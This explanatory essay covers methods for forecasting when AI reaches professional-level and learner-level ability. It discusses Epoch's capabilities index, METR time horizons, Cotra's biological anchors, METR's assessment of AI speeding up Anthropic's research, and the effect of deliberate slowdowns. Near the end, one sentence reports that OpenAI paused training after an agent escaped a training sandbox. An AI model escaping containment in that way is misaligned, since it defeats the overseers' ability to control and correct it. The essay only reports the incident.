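Extrapolating from a wider set of tests makes a forecast less dependent on software tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they never took the same tests. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

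According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. Extrapolating the trend gave 168 for mid-November 2026, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, a figure also shown on the data site Globaia. This was at the very top of the interval and about five months ahead of the trend. Part of the lead may be an artefact, since Epoch revises scores as new results arrive. For example, Lee gave GPT-6 Astra's score as 166, but by November it was 169.

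At 14 points a year, the index would reach about 188 in November 2027, but nobody can say what work a model with that score could do. No person has an ECI score. Hong found that the two highest-scoring models both failed to meet Epoch's own standard for employees. A single score also does not show differences between fields, such as GPT-6 Astra's 170 for mathematics and 164 for software.

Some forecasters convert ECI scores into time horizons to cover models that METR hasn't tested. One conversion, which Naam criticises, gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, more than four times what a single doubling since May would give. The ECI is useful for checking whether general progress has sped up or slowed down, but it doesn't supply the missing target.

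### A trend that may bend

Straight-line forecasts of the ECI can be badly wrong. Extending the older trend from September 2024 would have given a score of about 146 by November 2026, 28 points too low. Epoch AI looked for a break in trend in four measures of ability, including METR's horizons and a mathematics index, and found one in the ECI and some of the others when reasoning models arrived.

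Horizons might grow faster still. A person who can manage a six-month project can usually manage a one-year project, so each doubling may require fewer new skills than the last. Kokotajlo made a similar argument in reply to Ngo in 2023 and guessed that the horizon would become infinite in 2027. AI that speeds up AI research would also make horizons grow faster.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that this growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The argument is that companies could increase the computing power used for reinforcement learning much faster than their total computing budget while it took only a small share of that budget. Once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as total spending. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November still equals tenfold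 growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then.

A small change in doubling time has a large effect over nine doublings. If the first doubling after May 2026 takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the 80% horizon reaches a working year in June 2028 instead of June 2029, and becomes infinite in September 2029. If each doubling takes 10% longer instead, it reaches a working year in early 2031. The 10% figure is invented for illustration. METR found that steady exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 better than a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity, but changes this small would have been hard to detect.

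### Widening the range

Any doubt about the level of the horizon can be converted into a number of doublings, and then into months. This table starts from the first estimate above, which puts an 80% horizon of one working month between spring 2028 and autumn 2029.

| Change to the estimate | Doublings | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Target is a working week | 2.1 fewer | 8 to 14 months earlier |
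| Human times are wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 1.2 either way | 5 to 8 months either way |
| Target is a working year | 3.6 more | 14 to 25 months later |
| Real work is as hard as Naam's OpenAI figure implies | 5 more | 20 to 35 months later |
| Target is 99% reliability | About 6 more | 25 to 44 months later |
| The slowest field is 100 times behind | 6.6 more | 27 to 47 months later |

Messy work, unreliability and weak fields overlap, so the last three rows shouldn't simply be added together. An AI that improved at one would probably improve at the others. A target of one working week on METR's own tasks, at four months per doubling, gives the summer of 2027. A target of one working year with the full OpenAI gap, at seven months per doubling, gives the autumn of 2034. Most of the doubts about the target move the date later, while the recent doubling times move it earlier.

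These dates are for the professional level. METR times people with years of training on tasks that most 15-year-olds couldn't begin, so a long horizon is much stronger evidence of expertise than of the ability to learn a job. A model starts each METR task with nothing learned from the last one, so its horizon could keep doubling even if it got no better at retaining what it learns from month to month. Extrapolating a date for the 15-year-old level would require several years of results on a measure such as how often a model repeats a corrected mistake after eight weeks in a new job. The closest existing series is ARC-AGI-3, but its scores rose too quickly to establish a trend and are now close to the maximum.

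## Allowing for AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that whatever has driven it will keep growing as before. But AI does a growing share of the research that improves AI, which could steepen the trend, and a shortage of chips or electricity could flatten it. To allow for both, some forecasters instead estimate how much computing power and research human-level AI would take, then work out when companies will have supplied enough.

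### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known early forecast of this kind is a report on "biological anchors" that Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020 at Open Philanthropy. No system of the time was close enough to transformative AI to extrapolate from, so Cotra used living things to estimate how much computation training might take. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Over 30 years, or about a billion seconds, that makes 10²⁴ operations. All the nervous systems in the history of evolution may have performed around 10⁴¹. Cotra put most of the weight between these extremes, on estimates for using the methods then known to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She then forecast when somebody could afford the computation, given cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was in the early 2050s.

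The largest error was in the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra assumed that the computation needed for a given result would halve every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that for language models it had been halving about every eight months. Over ten years, the requirement falls 16-fold if it halves every two and a half years, and about 33,000-fold if it halves every eight months.

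In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander recalled that only one study of algorithmic progress existed when Cotra was writing, and that she rounded its figure towards slower progress. He recalled her other inputs as more or less correct. A reader suspected that a better figure wouldn't have helped, because social pressure would have led Cotra to adjust something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander found this explanation less likely after looking into it.

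In 2022, Cotra moved the median to about 2040. Since then, forecasters have mostly stopped comparing AI with brains and instead measure what existing AI systems can do. Later forecasting models, such as one Tom Davidson published in 2023, also allow for AI doing part of the research, which Cotra's didn't.

### What goes into effective compute

These newer models usually measure progress in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a company trains an AI system with four times as much compute as before, using a method that needs only a third as much for the same result, effective compute rises 12-fold.

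An AI company buys chips and the electricity to run them. It divides the chips among training, experiments and customers, and its researchers use the experiments to find better algorithms. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, and they can also take over some of the researchers' work. According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, revenue at the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, estimates that compute is tripling every year.

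Alexander expects effective compute to grow 1,000- to 10,000-fold by the end of the decade, which he thinks should improve AI about as much as the previous three years did. Nobody knows whether that would be enough to reach human level. As with time horizons, no agreed amount of effective compute corresponds to human level, so a forecaster has to set the target using some other measure of what AI can do.

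### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

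METR's main public measure is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This figure depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could still see a single jump in the spring and no lasting change of pace.

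The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers only the error in each model's score. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic's progress was also fairly slow before late 2025, which makes the later pace look faster. Most of the team settled on about twice the old pace but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

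METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try many more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but staff described "signs of life".

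Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. But METR controlled its own conclusions, and Anthropic's private estimate was similar. In August, Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic put it just below two and called a figure above two plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A factor of about two is therefore a reasonable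 central estimate for one company, on tasks with clear answers.

To see how much the factor matters, suppose that human-level AI is six years away at the old pace, an invented figure:

| Pace from the start of 2027 | Arrival |
|---|---|
| Old pace | End of 2032 |
| 1.4 times | Spring 2031 |
| 1.9 times | Early 2030 |
| 2.8 times | Early 2029 |
| 1.9 times at first, doubling every year | Late summer 2028 |

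A forecaster shouldn't apply this correction to a trend fitted to 2026 results. The 3.6-month doubling time for time horizons, for example, already includes whatever help AI gave its developers this year, so only a further speed-up would bring the forecast date forward.

### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works out how much more in three steps. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

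Cotra splits progress into training compute and algorithms. Training compute is still growing at its old rate, so the whole speed-up has to come from algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half of all progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (½ × 3 + ½ = 2). If they account for two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

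Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so that the pace of discovery equals the square root of their product. If experiment compute hasn't grown faster than usual, the whole speed-up has to come from labour, which must rise by the square of the speed-up. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour.

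The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. A company that makes discoveries faster also uses up the easy ones faster. Hiring grows at about its old rate, so AI has to help more each month to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the uplift would be around tenfold, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

Cotra compares a labour uplift of ten to a bubble in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside, so that thinking, reading and meetings all go ten times as fast. This is not the same as having ten times as many staff, and she doubts that Anthropic could have achieved such an uplift by hiring any number of people. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt also warns against confusing labour uplift with the speed-up on people's current tasks. A programmer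 may use AI to finish in an hour a chart that would otherwise take a day, but without AI she might never have made the chart.

The result is very sensitive to the second step. Greenblatt gives labour slightly more weight than experiments, with an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, but considers anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the uplift that each exponent implies, before allowing for harder ideas:

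| Exponent on labour | Algorithms improve 2 times as fast | 2.5 times | 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |

Greenblatt's best guess is 5.3, the figure in the middle of the table. He puts the equivalent figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around eight. Anthropic suggested in the spring that doubling its progress would take about ten times the uplift it had then. Its staff put that uplift at four, which implies a figure near 40.

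### What researchers report and what they produce

Anthropic's staff now say that the company's best internal model makes them about 12 times as fast, close to Cotra's figure of ten. But the number comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier staff survey for its sample size and wording, and because people generally have difficulty judging their own speed.

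The best reason for doubt comes from experiments that randomly allowed or forbade AI on programmers' tasks. In early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI although they believed it had sped them up. In the follow-up that METR (2026) reported in February, returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both results were consistent with no effect. The follow-up's figures probably understate the benefit, since the study tended to miss the developers and tasks that gained most from AI, and the tools have improved greatly since then.

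Kwa estimates the uplift from the amount of code people produce instead of asking them. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors added eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI helped with nothing else, the uplift is the square root of eight, or 2.8. The result hardly changes if coding and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. But AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people may ask for programs that are barely useful. Allowing for a mixture of important and unimportant code, Kwa puts the uplift at about 2.5. This figure is from the summer and excludes any help with reading, planning or choosing experiments.

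Even if the staff's figure of 12 is far too high, the true uplift could still be consistent with METR's estimate. In the spring, the staff reported an uplift of four and Greenblatt guessed 1.55, so the gain he estimated, 0.55, was less than a fifth of the three they claimed. Reducing the gain by the same proportion now would lower 12 to about three. Under his formula, a labour uplift of three makes algorithms improve 1.8 times as fast and total progress about 1.55 times as fast. That overall speed-up is below METR's central estimate but well inside the range that wouldn't have surprised its team.

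### The AI Futures Project before and after November

The AI Futures Project combines labour uplift, experiments and effective compute in one model. In August, Lifland and colleagues used it to forecast an Automated Coder, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

Their favourite method extrapolates the growth in coding uplift. An uplift of one means no help, so they subtract one to track what AI adds. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August, a doubling of AI's addition every five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The addition must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model converts the target into an amount of effective compute and simulates how AI's help speeds up the growth towards it. Setting the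 target from time horizons or from revenue gave similar dates. After weighing everything, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030.

Less than three months later, METR's assessment showed that the model had badly underestimated the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast (80% of a 90% increase is 72%). Kokotajlo's version of the August model predicted the most speed-up of the three authors' versions, but it put the chance of a figure that high by November at less than 4%. Greenblatt also did not predict it. Mowshowitz says he had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

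The project's new forecasts are mainly for a milestone called the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when a leading company would rather keep its AI researchers than its human ones. One of the project's methods tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments that turn out to be worth running.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| August model, keeping only simulated futures that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
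| Recent growth in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Rising uplift for each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures on how many research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, if better software alone can sustain the acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| Staff's reported uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

All the authors now think that SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

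The agreement between the methods is weaker support than it looks, because nearly all of them use data from Anthropic over the same few months. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from a model that had just failed, after keeping only the few simulated futures that fit the new figure. This selects unusual settings, which may fit for the wrong reason. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 moved the date later.

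The methods that use the 1.7 figure also treat it as settled, though METR would not have been surprised by a much lower one. Suppose, with invented numbers, a forecaster began November with a 10% chance that the true figure was 1.7 and a 90% chance that it was 1.3. If METR's findings are three times as likely when the figure is 1.7 as when it is 1.3, the 10% rises to 25%; if ten times as likely, it rises to 53%. How far to move depends mostly on how much weight the redacted evidence deserves, and only METR and Anthropic have seen that evidence.

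### Experiments, chips and power

Faster researchers still have to wait for results. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, points out that a team can now write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but running it still takes cluster time, electricity and clean data. If half the time it takes to test an idea is spent waiting for the computer, even infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace, unless they also chose better experiments or learned as much from smaller ones. Cotra's and Greenblatt's formulas have no such limit, and Greenblatt trusts his only for increases of up to about 30-fold.

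Anthropic may also have increased the number of chips it gives to experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong reason to do this. If Anthropic raised labour and experiment compute in proportion, then under Greenblatt's exponents AI would account for only 55% of the gain that METR attributes to it, or 44% of the whole acceleration. Doubling total progress would also require labour to rise only 2.5-fold above trend if experiment compute rose by as much, compared with 5.3-fold if labour rose alone.

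This argument deserves some weight because METR ruled out faster growth only in *training* compute. But Anthropic can't buy unlimited chips, and moving chips to experiments leaves fewer to use for training or rent to customers, so its experiment compute probably couldn't grow as much as its labour. Regular figures would help settle this. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that companies publish how they allocate their compute and how much of their research AI performs.

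*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The analysis behind this finding is redacted.

Over a longer period, chips and power matter more. Compute that triples every year grows 81-fold in four years, and chip factories, power stations and grid connections take years to build. Suppose, for illustration, that growth fell from threefold to 1.5-fold a year. If training compute normally supplies a third of progress, the direct loss would be about a fifth of the old pace, which would reduce METR's 1.9 to about 1.7. The indirect loss from having fewer chips for experiments would build up over several years. A shortage of chips or power is therefore a weak argument against a date in 2028 but a stronger one against assuming that a fast pace will last well into the 2030s.

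Money could run out before electricity does. Alexander guesses that a collapse in investment would slow progress by only a year or two, because Google or another rich company would hire its rivals' researchers and buy their data centres cheaply. A reader replied that nobody would then build new chip factories, so the amount of compute added each year would stop growing. Both could be right, because the delay could be small at first and grow later.

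### Erdil's case for a slower economy

In the 2023 dialogue, Ege Erdil's median for remote work was 40 years away. He had shortened it to about 30 years by the time Epoch AI recorded a debate between him and Matthew Barnett in 2025. Erdil accepted that models had improved enormously at mathematics and programming. He thought this mattered little because mathematics is one of perhaps hundreds of inputs to technological progress, and even if one input became free, the others would still limit the pace of progress.

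Erdil also thought that AI was improving slowly at what most jobs require, which is carrying out a plan competently and adapting it when circumstances change. Nearly everyone can do this, so it doesn't look impressive. But if people differ little at a skill, evolution has probably optimised it heavily, and engineers should find it difficult to copy. People must differ far more at chess, which evolution never optimised them for, because computers needed about 100,000 times as much effective compute to get from the level of a club player to that of a world champion. As an example of poor planning, he cited Claude, which took about 72 hours to get out of one cave in a Pokémon game although it had read many guides to the game.

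Since then, models have mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games, and the best now complete most of ORGWorld's simulated workdays. Erdil called revenue a more objective measure than mathematics scores, and had once expected the leading companies to take about ten years to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year. By July 2026, less than three years after the dialogue, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached an annual rate of $100 billion, so 30 years now looks too long by his own standard.

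The argument that progress depends on many inputs is stronger for economic growth than for human-level AI. A shortage of factories or laboratories would limit economic output however well AI could think, but it wouldn't stop a company from training a system that can do remote work. The inputs that matter there are the ones needed to build the system, including examples of ordinary jobs and reliable judgments of whether the work was good. Faster AI research won't necessarily supply either.

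### From AI research to every remote job

AI research suits AI unusually well. The work happens on computers, the company owns all the records, and a benchmark can often show within hours whether an idea worked. SAR could therefore arrive while AI was still mediocre at teaching or design, but it could also help close the remaining gaps. The entries below are judgements about how much it would help.

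| Gap | Level it holds back | How far automated AI research would help |
|---|---|---|
| Vision and consistency | Both | A great deal, because short experiments can test each improvement |
| Learning from a few examples | 15-year-old | A great deal, if a better algorithm exists to be found |
| Remembering over weeks | Both | Probably a great deal, though realistic tests take weeks |
| Price | Professional | A great deal, because better algorithms need less computation per task |
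| Separate training for rare occupations | Professional | A great deal, because AI could build hundreds of training projects cheaply |
| Work that no program can mark | Professional | Partly, because experts or customers still have to judge some of it |
| Knowledge inside a firm | Professional | Only indirectly, through better learning and memory |
| Lessons that take months or years to arrive | Professional | Very little |

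How long these improvements take again depends on the experiments. Suppose, for illustration, that closing the remaining gaps would take five years of research on algorithms at the old pace. With an uplift of ten and no extra compute, the research would go 3.5 times as fast under Greenblatt's formula and take 17 months. With an uplift of 30, it would take nine months. If waiting for experiments limits research to twice the old pace, it would take two and a half years. The AI Futures Project must expect a time near the short end of this range or below it, because it gives TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving in the same year as SAR.

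SAR might also leave much less than five years of work. To be worth more than a company's best researchers, an AI would probably have to run projects for months, learn from failed experiments and notice when a plan had stopped making sense. If it did all this through general learning, it would already be near the 15-year-old level and could soon learn other occupations. If it relied on careful notes and training specific to machine learning, it would have further to go and would first have to discover a better way of learning, as Marblestone suggested.

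Automated research should bring the 15-year-old level forward more than the professional level. The remaining obstacles to the 15-year-old level are mostly problems of algorithm design, which AI researchers can work on inside their own company. Reaching the professional level in the last few per cent of occupations also requires clients' files, experts' opinions and waiting for a financial year to pass, and faster research can't speed those up much.

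## Combining the evidence into one median

A forecaster who tries several methods will get different dates. A model in which AI speeds up its own development might give a median in 2028, a plain trend might give the end of 2030, and a panel of experts might give the 2050s. To combine them, the forecaster adjusts the forecasts so they all refer to the same event, then records the probability each one gives of that event happening by each of several dates. The forecaster then decides how much weight each source should get and takes the weighted average of the probabilities for each date. The combined median is the date at which this average reaches 50%.

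### Converting the sources to one event

Most sources forecast a slightly different event from the target. LEAP's experts give an overall chance of 20% by 2039, but their event requires a product that beats 90th-percentile professionals. A forecaster who thinks a laboratory system will match the median professional two years sooner should move that 20% to 2037.

A forecast for SAR, the superhuman AI researcher, needs the opposite correction, because closing the remaining gaps takes more time. That time is uncertain, so it should be a range rather than a fixed number of months. Lifland and colleagues describe how Halstead did this for the step from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. Halstead capped the step's length in each simulated future at two, five or ten years, or not at all, because the model doesn't include AI's help in designing and making chips. With 25% probability, Halstead also set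 a six-month minimum, in case the model left out some delays.

Sources also differ on whether they allow for a deliberate slowdown. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its documents implied that it was allowing for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. A panel that is asked what will actually happen presumably allows for them. The simplest solution is to adjust every source to assume no slowdown, raising the panel's figures a little, and then allow for a slowdown once at the end.

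A forecast should also allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model behind it. Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of the Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which Halstead cut to 60% and 80%. Lifland had made a larger correction to an earlier model, which gave December 2028 for a similar milestone. Lifland's own median was 2030, which Lifland now thinks looks more accurate.

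### A worked example for the professional level

Suppose that, after these conversions, a forecaster has the invented figures below for professional-level AI.

| Source | Weight | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up model | 40% | 60% | 75% | 88% |
| Plain trend | 35% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Expert panel | 25% | 3% | 6% | 14% |
| Weighted total | | 32% | 49% | 67% |

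The total for 2030 is 0.40 × 75 + 0.35 × 50 + 0.25 × 6, or 49%. It rises by about 3.5 points a year over the next five years, so it reaches 50% three or four months later. The median is therefore in spring 2031.

The median depends heavily on the weights. If the forecaster moves 15 points of weight from the speed-up model to the panel, the totals fall to 23%, 39% and 56%, and the median moves to spring 2034, even though nothing about AI has changed and many people would find either set of weights reasonable. The shift is this large because the total rises slowly after 2030, so each percentage point of probability moves the median by more than three months.

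### Why averaging the medians goes wrong

If the three medians are mid-2028, the end of 2030 and 2057, averaging them with the original weights would be quicker but would give about mid-2036, five years later than the median of the combined forecast.

The panel's distant date causes the problem. If the panelists moved their median from 2057 to 2097 without changing their probabilities up to 2035, the average would rise by ten years, to 2046. The combined median would stay in spring 2031, as it should, because the panelists' very low probability of human-level AI by then would not change.

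Some sources don't have a usable median. In Epoch AI's review of forecasts from 2022 and earlier, one model had a median after 2100 and another had a median after 3000. Epoch could still include both because they gave probabilities by 2050 (11% and 8%). Its weighted combination of five models gave a probability of 27% by 2050 and 54% by 2100, with a median of 2089.

Epoch added the models' probabilities but combined people's judgements by taking the geometric mean of the odds. A probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The method raises each judgement's odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and converts the product back to a probability. In the worked example, this gives 23%, 44% and 70%, and a median in early 2032.

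The geometric mean gives more influence to a source that is nearly certain, and a single source at 0% would force the combined figure to zero. Adding the weighted probabilities is safer when the sources are rival accounts of how AI will develop and the forecaster doesn't know which is right. The geometric mean may suit careful forecasters who have all considered much the same evidence. The choice of method can matter more than it does here, as Epoch found its combined dates even more sensitive to the method than to the weights.

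### Choosing the weights

Epoch's staff weighted each model by how likely they thought its assumptions and method were to be essentially accurate. Their weights varied widely. Among the first three respondents, the weight on Cotra's biological anchors ranged from 42% to 83%, although all three worked in the same place and had read the same report.

Lifland and colleagues also combine several methods, giving the most weight to coding uplift, partly because they have a clearer idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would bring than of what time horizon or revenue would correspond to one. The weights should also depend on how much of remote work the data cover and how accurate the source's earlier forecasts were.

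Each of the three sources in the example deserves a weight well above zero and well below 100%. The trend covers mostly software, and most of the speed-up model's evidence comes from a single company. The panel considers many things the other two leave out, such as professions with little data, but its members have been slow to notice progress.

A forecaster should count doubts about the architecture only once. If they lower the trend's probabilities because language models might stall, lowering its weight for the same reason would count the doubt twice. The competing-routes calculation can serve as a check on the total, or as another source, if the forecaster makes the same allowance for overlap.

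### The same calculation for the 15-year-old level

Most of the inputs change for the 15-year-old level. The plain trend doesn't apply, because time horizons measure trained expertise, but a forecaster can use a judgement about the five remaining gaps instead. The expert panel was forecasting professional work, so its dates are weak evidence about when AI will learn like a teenager. The Lindy calculation, assuming two missing ideas as big as the transformer, is a better sceptical source. The speed-up model's figures rise slightly after 2028, because automated research should help more with this level.

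The first two rows are invented, and the third uses the Lindy formula:

| Source | Weight | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up model | 40% | 60% | 78% | 90% |
| Judgement about the five gaps | 35% | 30% | 50% | 70% |
| Two missing ideas | 25% | 3% | 9% | 25% |
| Weighted total | | 35% | 51% | 67% |

The median is in late 2030, a few months before the median for the professional level. Moving 10 points of weight from the first row to the third would push it to late 2032, after the professional-level median. That change would be reasonable for someone who thinks that today's design can master professions but that lasting learning needs a discovery.

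Two medians also don't determine the chance that one event comes before the other. If AI can learn the last remote occupations only on the job, the 15-year-old level will come first, perhaps by a year or two. If developers can train AI separately for nearly every occupation, the professional level could come first by many years. Someone who gives the first case a 60% chance, for example, should give a 60% chance that the 15-year-old level comes first, however close the medians are.

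### Adding a deliberate slowdown

The totals so far assume that nobody holds AI back on purpose. Whether anyone will depends mostly on companies and governments, so it is clearer to estimate this separately.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project's model estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the project considers a slight underestimate.

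Delaying a training run by six weeks could lose Anthropic much of its lead while hardly changing the date of the first human-level system. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the later run can presumably use better methods, and its rivals can continue their work too. In the worked example, a three-day delay would lower the chance of professional-level AI by the end of 2030 by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

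Waiting periods would have a larger effect. Amodei proposes a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly better model to improve the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the effects in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* using the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent of Lifland's.

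| Measure | Lifland's median delay | Gould and Bostock's delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | None given |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks to SAR, 4 weeks to TED-AI | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months to SAR, 3.5–5 months to TED-AI | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

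These delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. A four-month delay would lower the worked example's 49% by about three percentage points.

OpenAI's proposal is harder to convert into months. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's leaders, Altman and Brockman, want the top AI companies to agree on limits to AI's ability relative to people, and to pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. They suggest measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. They don't say where the first limit should be, who would check or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of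 the future*, they also write that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

Limits on superintelligence could affect a forecast of when AI will match the median professional. OpenAI wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and monitoring could become difficult before AI can do every remote job. A system good enough for 99% of remote occupations would also be superhuman at many of them. A limit could therefore allow AI that can do the first few hundred occupations but delay AI that can do the last ones. Constantin reports that OpenAI already paused training and testing of its most capable models once, in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox.

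Governments could cause much longer delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues for laws that would slow development but calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project wants to go much further and delay superintelligence until 2040, more than a decade after it now expects it to arrive (Axios, *First look*, 2026). The tools for slowing development aren't ready. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop them.

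A forecaster can treat a fall in investment the same way as a deliberate delay. Alexander's guess that the delay would last a year or two is reasonable if chip factories keep expanding.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that all of this causes no important delay, a 30% chance of a two-year delay through regulation, an agreement between companies or a fall in investment, and a 10% chance of a ten-year delay through an international treaty. These figures are invented. Suppose also that both delays begin soon enough to affect every date in the table.

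| | By end of 2028 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 32% | 49% | 67% | Spring 2031 |
| Allowing for slowdown | 19% | 39% | 58% | Mid-2033 |

The chance by the end of 2030 is 39%, which is 60% of the original figure for 2030 (49%) plus 30% of the original figure for 2028 (32%). The ten-year delay adds nothing until the late 2030s. A forecaster should publish both medians, because people who agree about the technology could still give dates years apart if they disagree about politics. Someone deciding whether to support a slowdown needs the first median, while someone planning a career probably needs the second.

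### Common errors

Evidence that has been counted twice usually looks like agreement between separate estimates. When Lifland and colleagues forecast the Automated Coder in August, Kokotajlo was struck that their three methods gave basically the same answer "independently". But Kokotajlo had guessed the inputs for all three, and had chosen a longer doubling time for uplift partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt. The agreement justified only a little extra confidence, which is all Kokotajlo added. Averaging Kokotajlo's forecast with Lifland's would count part of Lifland's opinion twice.

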